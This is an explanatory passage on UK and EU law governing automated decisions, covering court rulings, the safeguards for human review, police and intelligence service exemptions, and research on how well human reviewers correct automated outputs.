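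A weakness of the Schufa ruling is that SCHUFA's legal position depends on what other companies do. MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* notes that whether a score has the necessary effect depends mainly on how lenders use it, and that the German court still had to establish whether the scores had played a determining role. An agency might therefore make an automated decision when it sends a score to a bank that follows it mechanically, but not when it sends the same score to a bank that treats it as one factor among many. The agency may not know how a particular bank uses its scores. Verfassungsblog (2023) also emphasises how much the result depends on the facts that the German court supplied.

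The CJEU identified the score as an earlier decision in which no bank employee had taken part, so it did not need to decide whether an employee's involvement was meaningful. The ruling therefore helps show which stage of a process a court may examine first, but it offers little guidance on how much work a reviewer must do.

### The Uber and Ola rulings in Amsterdam

On 4 April 2023, eight months before SCHUFA, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal directly addressed the role of human reviewers when it ruled in three cases against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Drivers had brought the cases with support from the campaign group Worker Info Exchange. Most of the drivers worked in the UK, but the cases concerned the EU GDPR.

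In one case, Uber permanently deactivated the accounts of four drivers for alleged fraud. Software first searched for signs of fraud using dozens of rules. A risk team then investigated, following internal protocols that required its members to consider other facts besides the software's information. De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber* explains that two employees had to agree before Uber could deactivate an account. The lower court had accepted in 2021 that this was meaningful human intervention.

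Either employee could prevent a deactivation, which appears to satisfy the ICO's criteria on influence and authority. But the appeal court did not accept that there had been real human intervention for three of the four drivers. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's account of the case, Uber had not explained how its staff influenced those decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the drivers or let them give their side. Uber had interviewed the fourth driver before deactivating his account, which the court considered enough to make real human intervention plausible.

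The court's reasons were more about evidence than procedure. *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling*, a trade press report by TaxiPoint, quotes the court's finding that the human part was not "much more than a purely symbolic act". Uber had not made clear the qualifications and knowledge of the staff, who worked in Krakow. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the judgment, adds that the court had no examples of the risk team contacting a driver after an initial block and then making a decision based on the conversation. The summary's closing paragraph gives the opposite result, apparently because it repeats the 2021 ruling.

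In a statement that TaxiPoint reproduces, Uber said that the court had failed to recognise its "robust processes" and that the rulings concerned only a few drivers deactivated between 2018 and 2020. The court did not condemn every decision by the risk team, and a company with the same procedure and better records might have won. The interview showed that a person had dealt with the individual case, which Uber could not show for the other three. It is not conclusive evidence of meaningful involvement, because an interviewer can listen to the driver and then follow the software.

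The other two cases concerned systems with less human involvement. One concerned how Uber matched drivers with passengers and calculated fares. In the other, Ola had to disclose information about its "fraud probability scores" and the earnings profiles it used to allocate work. At an earlier stage of the Ola case, the district court had ordered the company to explain the logic of one fully automated decision, the first time a Dutch court recognised a right to such an explanation (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021).

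The fares ruling also shows that a controller cannot always avoid the rules by dividing one important decision into many small ones. Uber sets a new fare for every trip, and a single fare may make little difference to a driver's income. But the court, quoted by TaxiPoint, considered that the pricing system "taken as a whole" affected drivers considerably, because its successive decisions together determined what they could earn.

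Whether a decision counted as solely automated determined what the drivers could find out about it. Metikoš criticises the court for limiting the right to an explanation of the logic to solely automated decisions, pointing out that an algorithm can play a crucial part even when a person formally decides. The Austrian regulator had taken a wider view of this right in 2020. Under the Amsterdam court's approach, evidence of a genuine human review can defeat a request for an explanation of the software, even if the software strongly influenced the reviewer.

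Both disputes continued after the judgments. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) records that in October 2023 the court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to comply with the April decision. Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) reports a later fine from the Dutch regulator, which Uber has appealed.

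### What weight do these rulings have in the UK?

UK courts do not have to follow SCHUFA. Under section 6 of the European Union (Withdrawal) Act 2018, CJEU decisions made after 11 p.m. on 31 December 2020 do not bind UK courts, although the courts "may have regard" to them where relevant. SCHUFA came almost three years later. The Amsterdam rulings have less formal standing because they come from another country's national court, but a UK judge can still find their reasoning persuasive.

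How persuasive the two rulings are will depend partly on the date of the disputed decision. Before 5 February 2026, the UK's Article 22 used essentially the same words as the EU version, so a court considering an older decision would have good reason to look at both. For newer decisions, the court must start with Article 22A, which refers to meaningful human involvement. The Amsterdam reasoning fits that text easily, since the Dutch court also asked whether the human involvement was real.

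SCHUFA is harder to apply in the UK. UK law still does not define "decision", so a judge could treat a score as one. However, the CJEU reasoned partly that Article 22 prohibited automated decisions in principle and that companies should not escape the prohibition. For ordinary data, the UK has replaced that prohibition with safeguards, which a judge might see as a reason to interpret "decision" more narrowly. The opposite argument seems at least as strong, because treating a score as a decision no longer makes it unlawful by default. It would instead require the agency to offer information and human intervention, which would address the gap that concerned the CJEU.

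A UK court could also protect someone like OQ without following SCHUFA. It could treat the bank's refusal as the decision and ask whether the bank employee met the ICO's criteria. An employee who knows only the score, and cannot find out how the agency calculated it, would struggle to understand its logic or consider the factors behind it. The bank's decision would then be solely automated, despite the employee's signature. The applicant would gain the right to a human review, but the bank might still be unable to explain the score.

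None of the examples in the ICO's draft chapter on scope involves one organisation producing a score and another making the decision. UK law firms have still taken the issue seriously. TLT's *SCHUFA case* describes the ruling as potentially significant for both credit reference agencies and lenders.

### An invented example: 1,000 loan applications

A hypothetical online lender receives 1,000 applications in a week. Its software gives each applicant a score from 0 to 100. Within seconds, the software refuses everyone who scores below 40 and accepts everyone who scores 60 or more. It sends the rest to underwriters with a suggested outcome. The underwriters can see the application, the bank statements and the main reasons for the score. They know how the scoring works, may phone the applicant, and can approve or refuse the loan on their own authority.

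The underwriters receive 200 applications and examine 170 of them properly. Late on Friday, one underwriter selects the remaining 30 and accepts the software's suggestions without opening any of the files.

| Score | Applications | What happens | Solely automated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 40 | 250 | Software refuses | Yes |
| 40 to 59, file examined | 170 | Underwriter decides | No |
| 40 to 59, file not opened | 30 | Underwriter accepts all suggestions at once | Yes |
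| 60 or more | 550 | Software accepts | Yes |

The 250 refusals are the easiest to classify. They were solely automated because the software evaluated each applicant and no one considered the result. A manager chose the cut-off of 40, but she did so before any of these people applied. If 20 of them later ask for a review and an underwriter approves five of their loans, all 250 original refusals still count as solely automated.

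The 550 acceptances belong in the same category, because an approval, like a refusal, can be a significant decision. The lender therefore needs safeguards for successful applicants too.

For the 170 files that the underwriters examined, the score determined only who would look at the application. Suppose they approved 95 and refused 75, sometimes against the software's suggestion. These decisions fall outside the ADM provisions because the underwriters had the information, authority and time to reach their own view. The remaining 30 fall within them because the underwriter did not use his training and powers for those applicants, although he had the same training and powers on Friday as on Monday. In total, 830 of the 1,000 decisions are solely automated.

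The lender might try to reduce that number by having a manager check 25 of the 250 refusals before the emails go out. If she examines the files properly and can reverse the result, those 25 refusals have meaningful human involvement, but the other 225 do not. The lender would then need to know which refusals she had checked, and would probably find it simpler to offer the safeguards to all 250.

Suppose the lender buys the scores from a credit reference agency. The classification of the lender's own decisions does not change. On the reasoning in SCHUFA, the agency has also made a decision about the 250 people who scored below 40, because the lender refuses all of them on the basis of the score. That reasoning does not extend to the 170 people whose files the underwriters examined, because the score did not determine their results. The agency produced all the scores in the same way, and only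 the lender's cut-offs separate the two groups.

### What the criteria leave undecided

Neither the statute nor the ICO's draft limits how much a reviewer may rely on a score. SCHUFA provides one reference point, a score that leads to refusal in almost all cases. The lateness warning provides another, since the HR manager can rely heavily on automated records and still take the decision herself. Part of the difference is that she can check the lateness with the employee, whereas a credit score is a prediction that a reviewer cannot verify by asking the applicant whether she will repay. Article 22A specifically mentions profiling, which supports closer examination when the reviewer relies on predictions.

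The underwriter's involvement was probably meaningful if she looked for things in the file that could have changed her mind, such as a recent pay rise or an error in the credit record, even if she gave the score great weight. If nothing in the file could have led her to disagree with the score, her involvement was not meaningful. This test is more useful than asking what percentage of the decision came from the score, which is usually impossible to measure. It is an interpretation of the criteria, and the ICO has not expressed the test in these terms.

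A reviewer who always agrees with the software is harder to assess, because she may be deferring to it or the software may simply be right. Suppose an underwriter accepts all 200 suggestions she receives, and that a careful reviewer would notice every wrong one. If each suggestion independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, a careful reviewer would still agree with all 200 about 13% of the time (0.99^200). If the chance of an error is 5%, the figure falls to roughly 1 in 28,500. Perfect agreement is therefore strong evidence of deference only if there were enough errors to find. In the invented example there probably would be, because the lender refers the applicants whose scores are least decisive.

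Someone who studies each file and agrees with the recommendation every time has in one sense followed a routine, but she has still considered every case. The older guidance against "routinely" applying recommendations therefore does not settle whether her part was meaningful. Article 22A concerns her part in each decision, so a pattern of agreement can only be evidence of what she did. The Amsterdam court treated evidence in a similar way when it looked for real cases in which a conversation with a driver had informed the outcome.

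The ICO's draft proposes no minimum override rate, meaning a share of automated outputs that reviewers must change before decisions take effect. Such a rate would give controllers a clear target, but it would also encourage reviewers to reverse correct results to meet it. A controller whose reviewers never change an output will need other evidence that they examined the files.

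## What must happen when someone asks for a human to look again?

If someone asks for a human review of an automated decision, the controller must have a person who is able to change the decision look at it, and must normally answer within a month. The law calls this human intervention. It is one of four safeguards in Article 22C of the UK GDPR. The others are information about the decision, a chance to make representations and a way to contest the outcome. The controller does not have to reach a different result. Police forces and the intelligence services have their own versions of these rules. Police can sometimes withhold the safeguards if a human reconsiders the decision without waiting for a request.

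### The four safeguards in order

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* requires the controller to "provide" the person with information about the decision. For the other three safeguards, the controller need only "enable" the person to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. A lender must therefore inform every applicant its software refuses, including those who never reply. It has to do the rest only for applicants who contact it.

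The safeguards form a natural sequence in which a person learns of the decision and the reasons for it, adds facts or arguments, has a human review the case and disputes the result. The ICO's draft guidance chapter *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) accepts that people may in practice use the last three at once when they challenge a decision.

Human intervention takes place after the decision, unlike human involvement, which takes place before it and determines whether the ADM provisions apply. If a recruiter reads the warehouse applicant's form only because the applicant complains about her rejection, the recruiter is intervening, and the original decision remains solely automated.

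### What the person must be told

Article 22C information concerns one decision about one person, so the ICO separates it from a privacy notice, which describes in general terms how a system works. In the ICO's view, the information must explain how the controller reached the decision and its actual impact. A loan applicant, for example, might need to know which data the software used, what period the data covered, what the system decided and which risk factors it identified. The controller should also disclose whether it used profiling and whether another organisation's data influenced the result. The law firm Slaughter and May says in *New ICO guidance on ADM* that people's rights largely carry over from the old law, but that the duty to provide this information has become more prominent in the draft.

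The statute itself requires only "information about decisions", and a lender could argue that an email saying "our system has declined your application" is enough. The ICO's reading is more convincing because the other safeguards depend on the applicant knowing what counted against her. If she doesn't know, she can only guess which documents to send, and the reviewer will probably receive evidence on the wrong point.

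The controller must also explain how to use the other three safeguards, and the ICO advises controllers to do so when they communicate the decision. The ICO also expects controllers to understand the rules or factors behind their automated decisions, and recommends a system with an audit trail of the key decision points.

### The right of access and the Dun & Bradstreet ruling

People can also ask for an explanation under Article 15, which gives them a right to a copy of their personal data and to information about how the controller uses it. Under Article 15(1)(h), this includes meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions and their expected consequences. Schedule 6 to the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* now applies this provision to decisions that need Article 22C safeguards, and makes the same change to the rules on privacy notices. If a recruiter gives an application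 real consideration before rejecting it, the applicant is therefore not guaranteed an explanation of the software's logic, even if the software's score influenced the recruiter.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025, the CJEU considered how much a company has to explain. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman known as CK a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit information company, found her insufficiently creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that trade secrecy meant it did not have to tell her anything more.

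The company lost in 2019. It had said that certain socio-demographic data received "equal weighting", but the Austrian court found that CK could not understand from this how the company had arrived at her score. The judgment became final, but the company gave her no further information. Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcing it, decided that she had already received enough.

CK challenged the council's decision in the Vienna administrative court, which appointed an expert. The expert thought CK needed at least the data behind her score, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor and the intervals within which different data produced the same value. The company would also have to list scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check its answer. The court had good reason to want this check, because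 the information the company had given CK showed very good credit standing, whereas the actual profiling had led to her being refused.

The CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. This was mainly because people cannot effectively give their view of a decision or contest it without understanding the reasons for it. A formula alone is not enough, nor is a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. A system's complexity does not excuse the controller from giving an explanation. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different.

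This was less than the expert had recommended, although the company would still have to explain any difference between the actual profiling and the result it had reported to CK. The court required a controller that claims trade secrecy to give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see. An Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret was incompatible with the GDPR.

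Like SCHUFA, the ruling does not bind UK courts, but its reasoning fits the new UK rules better than SCHUFA's does. It relies on the rights to express a view and to contest the decision, which are in Article 22C, rather than on the old prohibition. A controller could argue that Article 22C has its own information duty, so there is less need to read a right to a full explanation into Article 15. That argument would make little practical difference if the courts interpreted the Article 22C duty as broadly as the ICO does.

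The ICO's chapter on safeguards does not include the CJEU's suggestion of telling people how a change in their data would have affected the result, although this could help applicants a great deal. An applicant who learns that an extra £200 of monthly income would have changed the decision knows what to try to prove. But she also needs to know what income the software used, or she may not notice that the figure was wrong.

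### What the reviewer needs

Making representations means giving one's view of the decision and any information the controller may have missed. The ICO wants this to be quick and easy, and expects controllers to consider people's needs and whether the effects of the decision can still be reversed. The warehouse applicant could explain at this stage that her test froze.

The ICO expects much the same of the reviewer as of a person involved before the decision. The reviewer should have the authority to change the result, consider the relevant data and have suitable training, including on the risks of bias and discrimination.

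The draft goes further by saying that the reviewer should have access to all the relevant data and original facts the system used, and should consider any new evidence from the person affected.

The ICO expects reviewers to "assess and review any reconsideration of the decision before it is applied". The wording is awkward, but the most sensible interpretation is that software must not take the second decision alone. If a lender enters an applicant's corrected income, runs the score again and automatically emails her the new result, the second decision is also automated and there has been no human intervention.

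The controller should keep a record of how the reviewer considered the case. Even thorough spot checks do not satisfy the human review safeguard, because the person affected must be able to start the review.

The ICO says little about the right to contest, except that controllers must tell people about it and have a process, which can be simple, for challenges or appeals. It does not explain how contesting a decision differs from asking for human intervention. One plausible difference is that a person who contests a decision should get an answer to her argument. If she claims that a debt on her credit file belongs to someone else, a reviewer who rechecks the file but ignores that claim has intervened without dealing with the challenge.

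It is also unclear whether she can contest the reviewer's conclusion. Article 22C allows people to contest decisions based solely on automated processing. If a reviewer properly considers the case and confirms the refusal, that second decision is not solely automated, so the article probably gives her no right to contest it. The controller can still offer a further appeal.

### How long can the review take?

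Article 12A of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, in its current UK version, gives the controller one month to respond. The month normally starts when the controller receives the request, but it starts later if the controller has reasonable doubts about the person's identity and asks for proof. The controller can extend the period by two months if the complexity or number of the person's requests makes this necessary. It must tell the person about the extension and the reasons for it within the first month.

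Under Article 12, the review is free unless the controller can prove that the request is manifestly unfounded or excessive. A controller that takes no action must explain why and tell the person that they can complain to the regulator or go to court. The controller can pause the deadline for responding to an access request while it asks which information the person wants, but it cannot do this for a request for human intervention.

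The controller must act without undue delay and, in an ordinary case, within a month at most. The review may still come too late, because Article 22C does not suspend the decision in the meantime. A retailer could fill all twenty warehouse jobs before it answers a rejected applicant.

The person affected no longer has a fixed deadline for asking. Section 14 of the 2018 Act, which the DUAA repealed, set a limit of one month. But section 14 also let people ask for a new decision that was not solely automated, and Article 22C does not expressly include that option.

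### One loan refusal from notice to outcome

In this invented case, a woman applies online for a £6,000 loan on 2 March 2026. The lender's software reads six months of her current account statements, checks her credit file and scores her 34 out of 100. The cut-off is 40, so it refuses her within seconds.

The refusal email tells her that no person took part in the decision. It lists the data the software used and names the two factors that lowered her score most: an average income of £1,533 a month and a missed credit card payment in October. It adds that an average income of about £1,900 would have raised her score to 40. She can use a link to reply, send documents and ask for a review.

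She sees the mistake immediately. She takes home £2,300 a month, but since January her employer has paid her salary into a new account, so the software found only four salary payments and divided the total by six. The missed payment is genuine. On 9 March she sends a payslip and statements from the new account, says the refusal is wrong and asks for a person to look at it. With one message she has made representations, requested human intervention and contested the decision. The lender has until early April to answer.

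An underwriter opens the case on 18 March. She has the original statements, the credit file, the factors behind the score and the new documents, and she can approve the loan on her own authority. She corrects the income and reruns the software, which gives a score of 47. She then considers the missed payment and checks that the applicant can afford the repayments. On 20 March she approves the loan, tells the applicant why the result changed and records what she examined.

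If the first email had said only that the applicant did not meet the lending criteria, she might have written at length about the missed payment and never mentioned the new account. The underwriter could then have read every document in the file and still confirmed the refusal.

The underwriter could also have refused the loan after correcting the income, for example because the applicant already had large debts. The lender would still have complied with Article 22C, which gives people a right to a review but not to a different outcome.

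### How demanding is Article 22C?

Under Article 22C, the person affected has to ask for human review. Someone who is busy, discouraged or unsure of her rights is left with the automated decision, even if a reviewer would have changed it in minutes. Good information makes it easier to ask, but the controller does not have to review the cases of people who don't.

The statute also sets no standard for the review. It does not define "human intervention" or require it to be meaningful. The ICO says that the review "cannot be tokenistic" and must be capable of changing the decision, but it mostly uses "should" rather than "must" for its more detailed expectations about training and evidence. The intervention must come from the controller, so the applicant has no right to an independent reviewer.

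Article 22C(1) is better read as requiring a review that can change the decision, because it requires safeguards for the person's "rights, freedoms and legitimate interests". A controller might object that Parliament deliberately chose a low standard, since the same Act expressly requires "meaningful human involvement" when police reconsider certain decisions. Even if the review must be able to change the decision, there is room to disagree about how carefully the reviewer must look.

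### Why the ICO wants controllers to monitor overturn rates

The overturn rate is the share of automated decisions that change after the people affected ask for a review. The ICO advises controllers to analyse the results of these reviews because regular changes may be a sign that the system is working badly. In the loan case, the software's mistake about income could affect anyone who had recently changed bank accounts. Correcting one woman's result does not help the others, and Article 22C does not expressly require the lender to reopen their cases.

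The overturn rate covers only the decisions that people asked to have reviewed. Suppose software refuses 250 loans, 20 applicants ask for a review and an underwriter approves five of them. The overturn rate is 25%, but the lender has changed only 2% of all refusals. If the other 230 applicants had equally good cases, about 57 of them should also have received loans. The true number is probably lower, because people with strong cases have more reason to ask. The lender could get a better estimate by reviewing a random sample of the applicants who did not ask.

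If reviewers rarely overturn decisions, the software may be accurate, or the reviewers may be reluctant to disagree with it. The ICO does not specify how frequent changes must be before they require action.

### When can police withhold the safeguards?

Sections 50A to 50D of the *Data Protection Act 2018* set parallel rules for police forces and other law enforcement authorities. They use the same test of meaningful human involvement and the same four safeguards, but apply only if the effect on the person is adverse. A decision based on sensitive data also needs either explicit consent to all the processing or a law that requires or authorises it.

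Before February 2026, police needed legal authority for any solely automated decision of this kind. ICO's *The Data Use and Access Act 2025 (DUAA)* tells law enforcement agencies that they can now take such decisions in more circumstances. It is unclear how often they do. ICO's *Right not to be subject to automated decision-making*, which describes the previous rules, called solely automated decisions with an adverse outcome "rarely used" in law enforcement.

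Section 50C(3) lets police withhold the safeguards if three conditions are all met. An exemption must be required for one of the reasons listed in the section, the force must reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, and the reconsideration must have meaningful human involvement. The listed reasons are:

- to avoid obstructing an official or legal inquiry, investigation or procedure
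- to avoid prejudicing the prevention, detection, investigation or prosecution of crime, or the execution of criminal penalties
- to protect public security
- to safeguard national security
- to protect the rights and freedoms of others.

The government's summary of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* describes this as an exemption for "certain, limited, reasons", while the ICO presents the reconsideration as a new safeguard. Both descriptions are accurate, because the person loses the right to information and the right to ask for a review, but the force must still carry out a review that she does not know about. If no officer reconsiders the decision, the force has no exemption under section 50C for withholding the safeguards.

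The word "required" means that a force cannot rely on the exemption merely because it is convenient. The force should have to show why it could not give the person the safeguards in that case. If the exemption applies, however, the person loses all four safeguards, even if the force needed to conceal only some of its reasons.

The standard for this review is stricter than the wording of Article 22C. Under section 50C(5), anyone judging whether the human involvement was meaningful must consider how far the new conclusion was reached through profiling. An officer who only confirms that the software produced a high score will struggle to meet that standard.

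A hypothetical police force is investigating a series of night-time burglaries. Its software analyses number-plate camera records, scores vehicles by how often they passed near the burgled homes and lists the highest-scoring ones for patrols to stop. Nobody checks the list. One of the cars belongs to a nurse who visits patients at night, and patrols stop her four times in two weeks. Being on the list probably has a significant adverse effect on her, although a force could dispute this.

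The force has a plausible reason to withhold the safeguards, because the burglars might change cars if it told everyone on the list. If it does withhold them, an officer must reconsider the nurse's listing as soon as reasonably practicable, without her having to request it. The officer could check whether her car made the same journeys on nights without burglaries and remove it from the list if it did. But the officer may be unable to ask the nurse about her journeys without revealing the investigation, so she may not get to give the explanation that would settle the matter.

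Section 50C does not state what happens when the reason for secrecy ends. The exemption applies if it "is required", and the present tense supports the view that the force must provide the safeguards once the investigation is over. But the section does not expressly require the force to tell the nurse at that point about the listing or the officer's conclusion.

### The rules for the intelligence services

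Section 96 of the *Data Protection Act 2018* still bars the intelligence services from using entirely automated processing to take a decision that significantly affects a person, unless the law requires or authorises the decision, the person consents, or the decision relates to a contract with that person.

Section 97 of *Part 4 Intelligence services processing* (2018) adds a right to intervene in decisions that the law requires or authorises. The intelligence service must notify the person of the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. The person then has one month to ask the service to reconsider or to take a new decision by other means, and the service has one month to consider the request and reply in writing. Many people may never be notified, because section 110 of the Act lifts these duties where national security requires it.

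| | Article 22C of the UK GDPR | Police: section 50C | Intelligence services: sections 96 and 97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | ADM allowed with safeguards | Allowed with safeguards | Prohibited, with exceptions |
| Effect on the person | Legal or similarly significant | The same, but only if adverse | Legal or otherwise significant |
| Who starts the review | The person affected | The person affected, or the force if it withholds the safeguards | The person affected, after notification |
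| Time allowed | One month, plus up to two more | As soon as reasonably practicable if the force withholds the safeguards | One month |
| Type of review | Human intervention, which the statute does not define | Meaningful human involvement if the force withholds the safeguards | Reconsideration, or a new decision that is not entirely automated |

The DUAA weakened the option of a new decision by changing "solely" to "entirely" in section 97. Under this looser test, an intelligence service could answer a request by running the software again and giving an officer the chance to object, even if the officer never opened the file.

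## Do human reviewers correct automated outputs?

Human reviewers correct some automated errors, but they miss many others and sometimes replace a right output with a wrong one. In recent experiments, people screening CVs largely followed a racially biased system's recommendations, and hiring and lending professionals often rejected recommendations that would have earned them more money. Doctors who checked a language model's answers made fewer mistakes than they did alone, but more than the model did alone. Almost all of this evidence comes from experiments that did not affect real jobs, loans or patients.

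### Following a biased system in CV screening

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people in the United States to choose candidates for 16 occupations. They found participants through an online panel and did not look for professional recruiters. In each task, participants had four minutes to read a job description and five CVs and pick three people to interview. Four candidates had similar qualifications. Two were White, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth was unqualified, so anyone who avoided him had to choose two people from one racial group and one from the other.

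The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves and presented them as AI output. Each participant completed one task without recommendations, one with balanced recommendations, one with moderate bias and one with severe bias. The moderately biased recommendations either favoured White candidates at the same rate as three real language models had, or reversed that preference. Under severe bias, all the recommended candidates came from one racial group. The results for high-status jobs, such as construction manager, were as follows.

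| Recommendations | How often the system favoured White candidates | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against White candidates | 0% | 9% |

The pattern for low-status jobs was similar, although severe bias influenced participants slightly less. Hiring experience had no detectable effect in an exploratory analysis. Even participants who thought the recommendations were poor sometimes followed them.

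Deference was probably near its strongest in this experiment, because the candidates were so evenly matched that their CVs gave participants little reason to disagree with the recommendation, and participants lost nothing by choosing poorly. But controllers often send close cases to a person. In the invented lender's system, for example, underwriters saw only applicants with middling scores. In the experiment, every recommended candidate could do the job, so each choice looked reasonable on its own. A recruiter who sees one shortlist at a time has little chance of noticing a bias that appears only across many decisions.

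### Why do reviewers miss errors?

Automation bias also occurs with systems that don't use AI. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) describe it as comparatively old and well documented in aviation, with technical, psychological and social causes that can interact. It leads to two kinds of error, which *Trusting the Tool* (2026) calls errors of commission and omission. A recruiter makes the first by rejecting a good applicant because of a wrong score, and the second by shortlisting a driver without a licence because the system raised no warning.

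In 2010, Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed over-reliance on automation in aviation, medicine and the military. Their influential explanation, as summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), was that over-reliance stems from how people divide limited attention, and that people are especially likely to skip an independent check under heavy mental load. A 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues found that over-reliance could also lead users of clinical decision tools to adopt wrong judgements.

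Later work suggests that training does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in which doctors could choose whether to consult a language model. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six fictitious patients. ChatGPT's suggestions were error-free for one group and contained deliberate, clinically significant errors for the other. About 70% of the physicians consulted it, and the group with flawed advice scored significantly lower.

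*Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), a notice from the university KAUST for a research talk, puts the difference at 14 percentage points. It describes the comparison group as unassisted, but those doctors had error-free advice. The 14 points therefore include both the harm from bad advice and the loss of good advice, so the harm alone may be smaller.

Reviewers also miss errors that they lack the knowledge to recognise. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online participants to check figures supposedly extracted by an AI from tables of company emissions. The researchers had chosen the figures and planted the errors. Participants caught 82% of spelling errors, such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules for what counted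 as a valid figure. Only 21% of participants accepted one correct figure that required similar knowledge.

An underwriter may reliably correct mistyped incomes, which are simple errors like swapped digits, and still miss a harder error in every file, such as a score that misuses a type of income. A high catch rate for simple mistakes is therefore poor evidence that reviewers can find faults in the scoring itself.

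Participants with a favourable view of AI missed more errors, while sceptics were more accurate overall, although they also changed more of the correct figures. Whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong made no difference to later performance, so participants apparently did not use the system's early accuracy to decide how closely to check it.

A reviewer can also notice an error without correcting it, as when a recruiter doubts an automated score but lets the rejection stand. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked a language model's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts disagreed with 44% of the wrong ratings and 10% of the correct ones. But they revised their own ratings for 21% of the wrong ones, barely more than the 17% they revised for correct ones.

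### Overriding right outputs

Review can make decisions worse even if the reviewers are good at finding errors, because a fairly accurate system produces many more right outputs than wrong ones, so reviewers have more chances to introduce errors than to correct them. Suppose reviewers check yes-or-no decisions and change every output they disagree with. If they disagree at the same rates as the EduPanel experts, they correct 44% of the wrong outputs and change 10% of the right ones to wrong.

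| Wrong before review | Errors corrected | Right outputs spoiled | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 22 | 95 | 123 |
| 100 | 44 | 90 | 146 |
| 200 | 88 | 80 | 192 |
| 300 | 132 | 70 | 238 |

At these rates, review reduces the number of errors only if the system is wrong in more than about 19% of cases. The rates come from experts judging teaching videos, so they do not predict how underwriters would perform. Still, they show why a high override rate can be a bad sign. With 50 errors, these reviewers would change 117 outputs, 95 of them wrongly. Such results lend some support to Ben Green's argument against relying on rules that require human oversight.

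A study by the European Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, found that the professionals it tested disagreed with a system more often than was in their own interest. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) first had 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany add up numbers against the clock and play a game in which they decided how much borrowed money to return. The researchers used the results to train software that predicted performance from characteristics such as age, education and income.

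In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals from the same countries chose one of these "applicants" from each of 12 pairs. Their pay depended on how well an applicant they chose had performed. One group decided alone, another received recommendations from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality, and a third received them from a "generic" system that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of system they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

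The recommendations influenced choices only weakly. Even when the system rated one applicant two grades higher than the other, professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the system. Because they so often didn't follow it, professionals who received recommendations earned no more than those who didn't. They were also no more likely to follow the fair system than the generic one.

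The paper calls this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. The result may differ from that of the CV experiment partly because these participants were professionals with money at stake and their own views about good applicants. The applicants also differed in age, education and income, which gave participants reasons to prefer the one the system had rated lower, whereas Wilson and colleagues made their candidates almost interchangeable. Neither experiment therefore shows how recruiters in general respond to a score.

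### Bringing personal preferences into the review

The Joint Research Centre experiment tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. Without recommendations, the professionals favoured women and Germans. With the fair system, the preference for women disappeared, but the preference for Germans remained. With the generic system, they discriminated against women and Italians. In a later summary, EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

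Gaudeul and colleagues also conclude that participants overrode the fair system to favour the kinds of applicants they preferred. Their data support part of this claim. Before making any choices, participants stated which characteristics they preferred, and these preferences predicted whom they chose. But the preferences had about the same influence in all three groups. The professionals' existing biases therefore affected their choices, but the experiment does not show that having recommendations to override made those biases stronger or weaker.

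When a controller adds a reviewer to correct a biased score, the reviewer may remove some of the software's bias but add some of her own, and the totals may not show either. If she overrides twenty rejections, for instance, most of them may be for people of her own nationality.

There is little evidence on selective overriding in real hiring. Kaya and Bogers (2026) report that few studies compare the fairness of human, AI and AI-assisted hiring decisions. To see whether stereotyped choices could be reduced, Wilson and colleagues had some participants take a test of unconscious racial associations before screening CVs. These participants tended to make fewer stereotyped choices, by up to 13%, but none of the direct comparisons between groups was statistically significant.

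### The effects of workload, accountability and explanations

Under time pressure, people may make larger mistakes without accepting wrong advice more often. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, with and without AI advice. Across 560 assessments with advice, they abandoned a correct judgement for a wrong one 38 times (about 7%) and used the advice to correct their own mistakes 29 times. The 7% rate stayed the same under time pressure, but the estimates were further from the truth. These figures are descriptive and based on a small number of changed judgements, so we cannot conclude from them how workload affects review.

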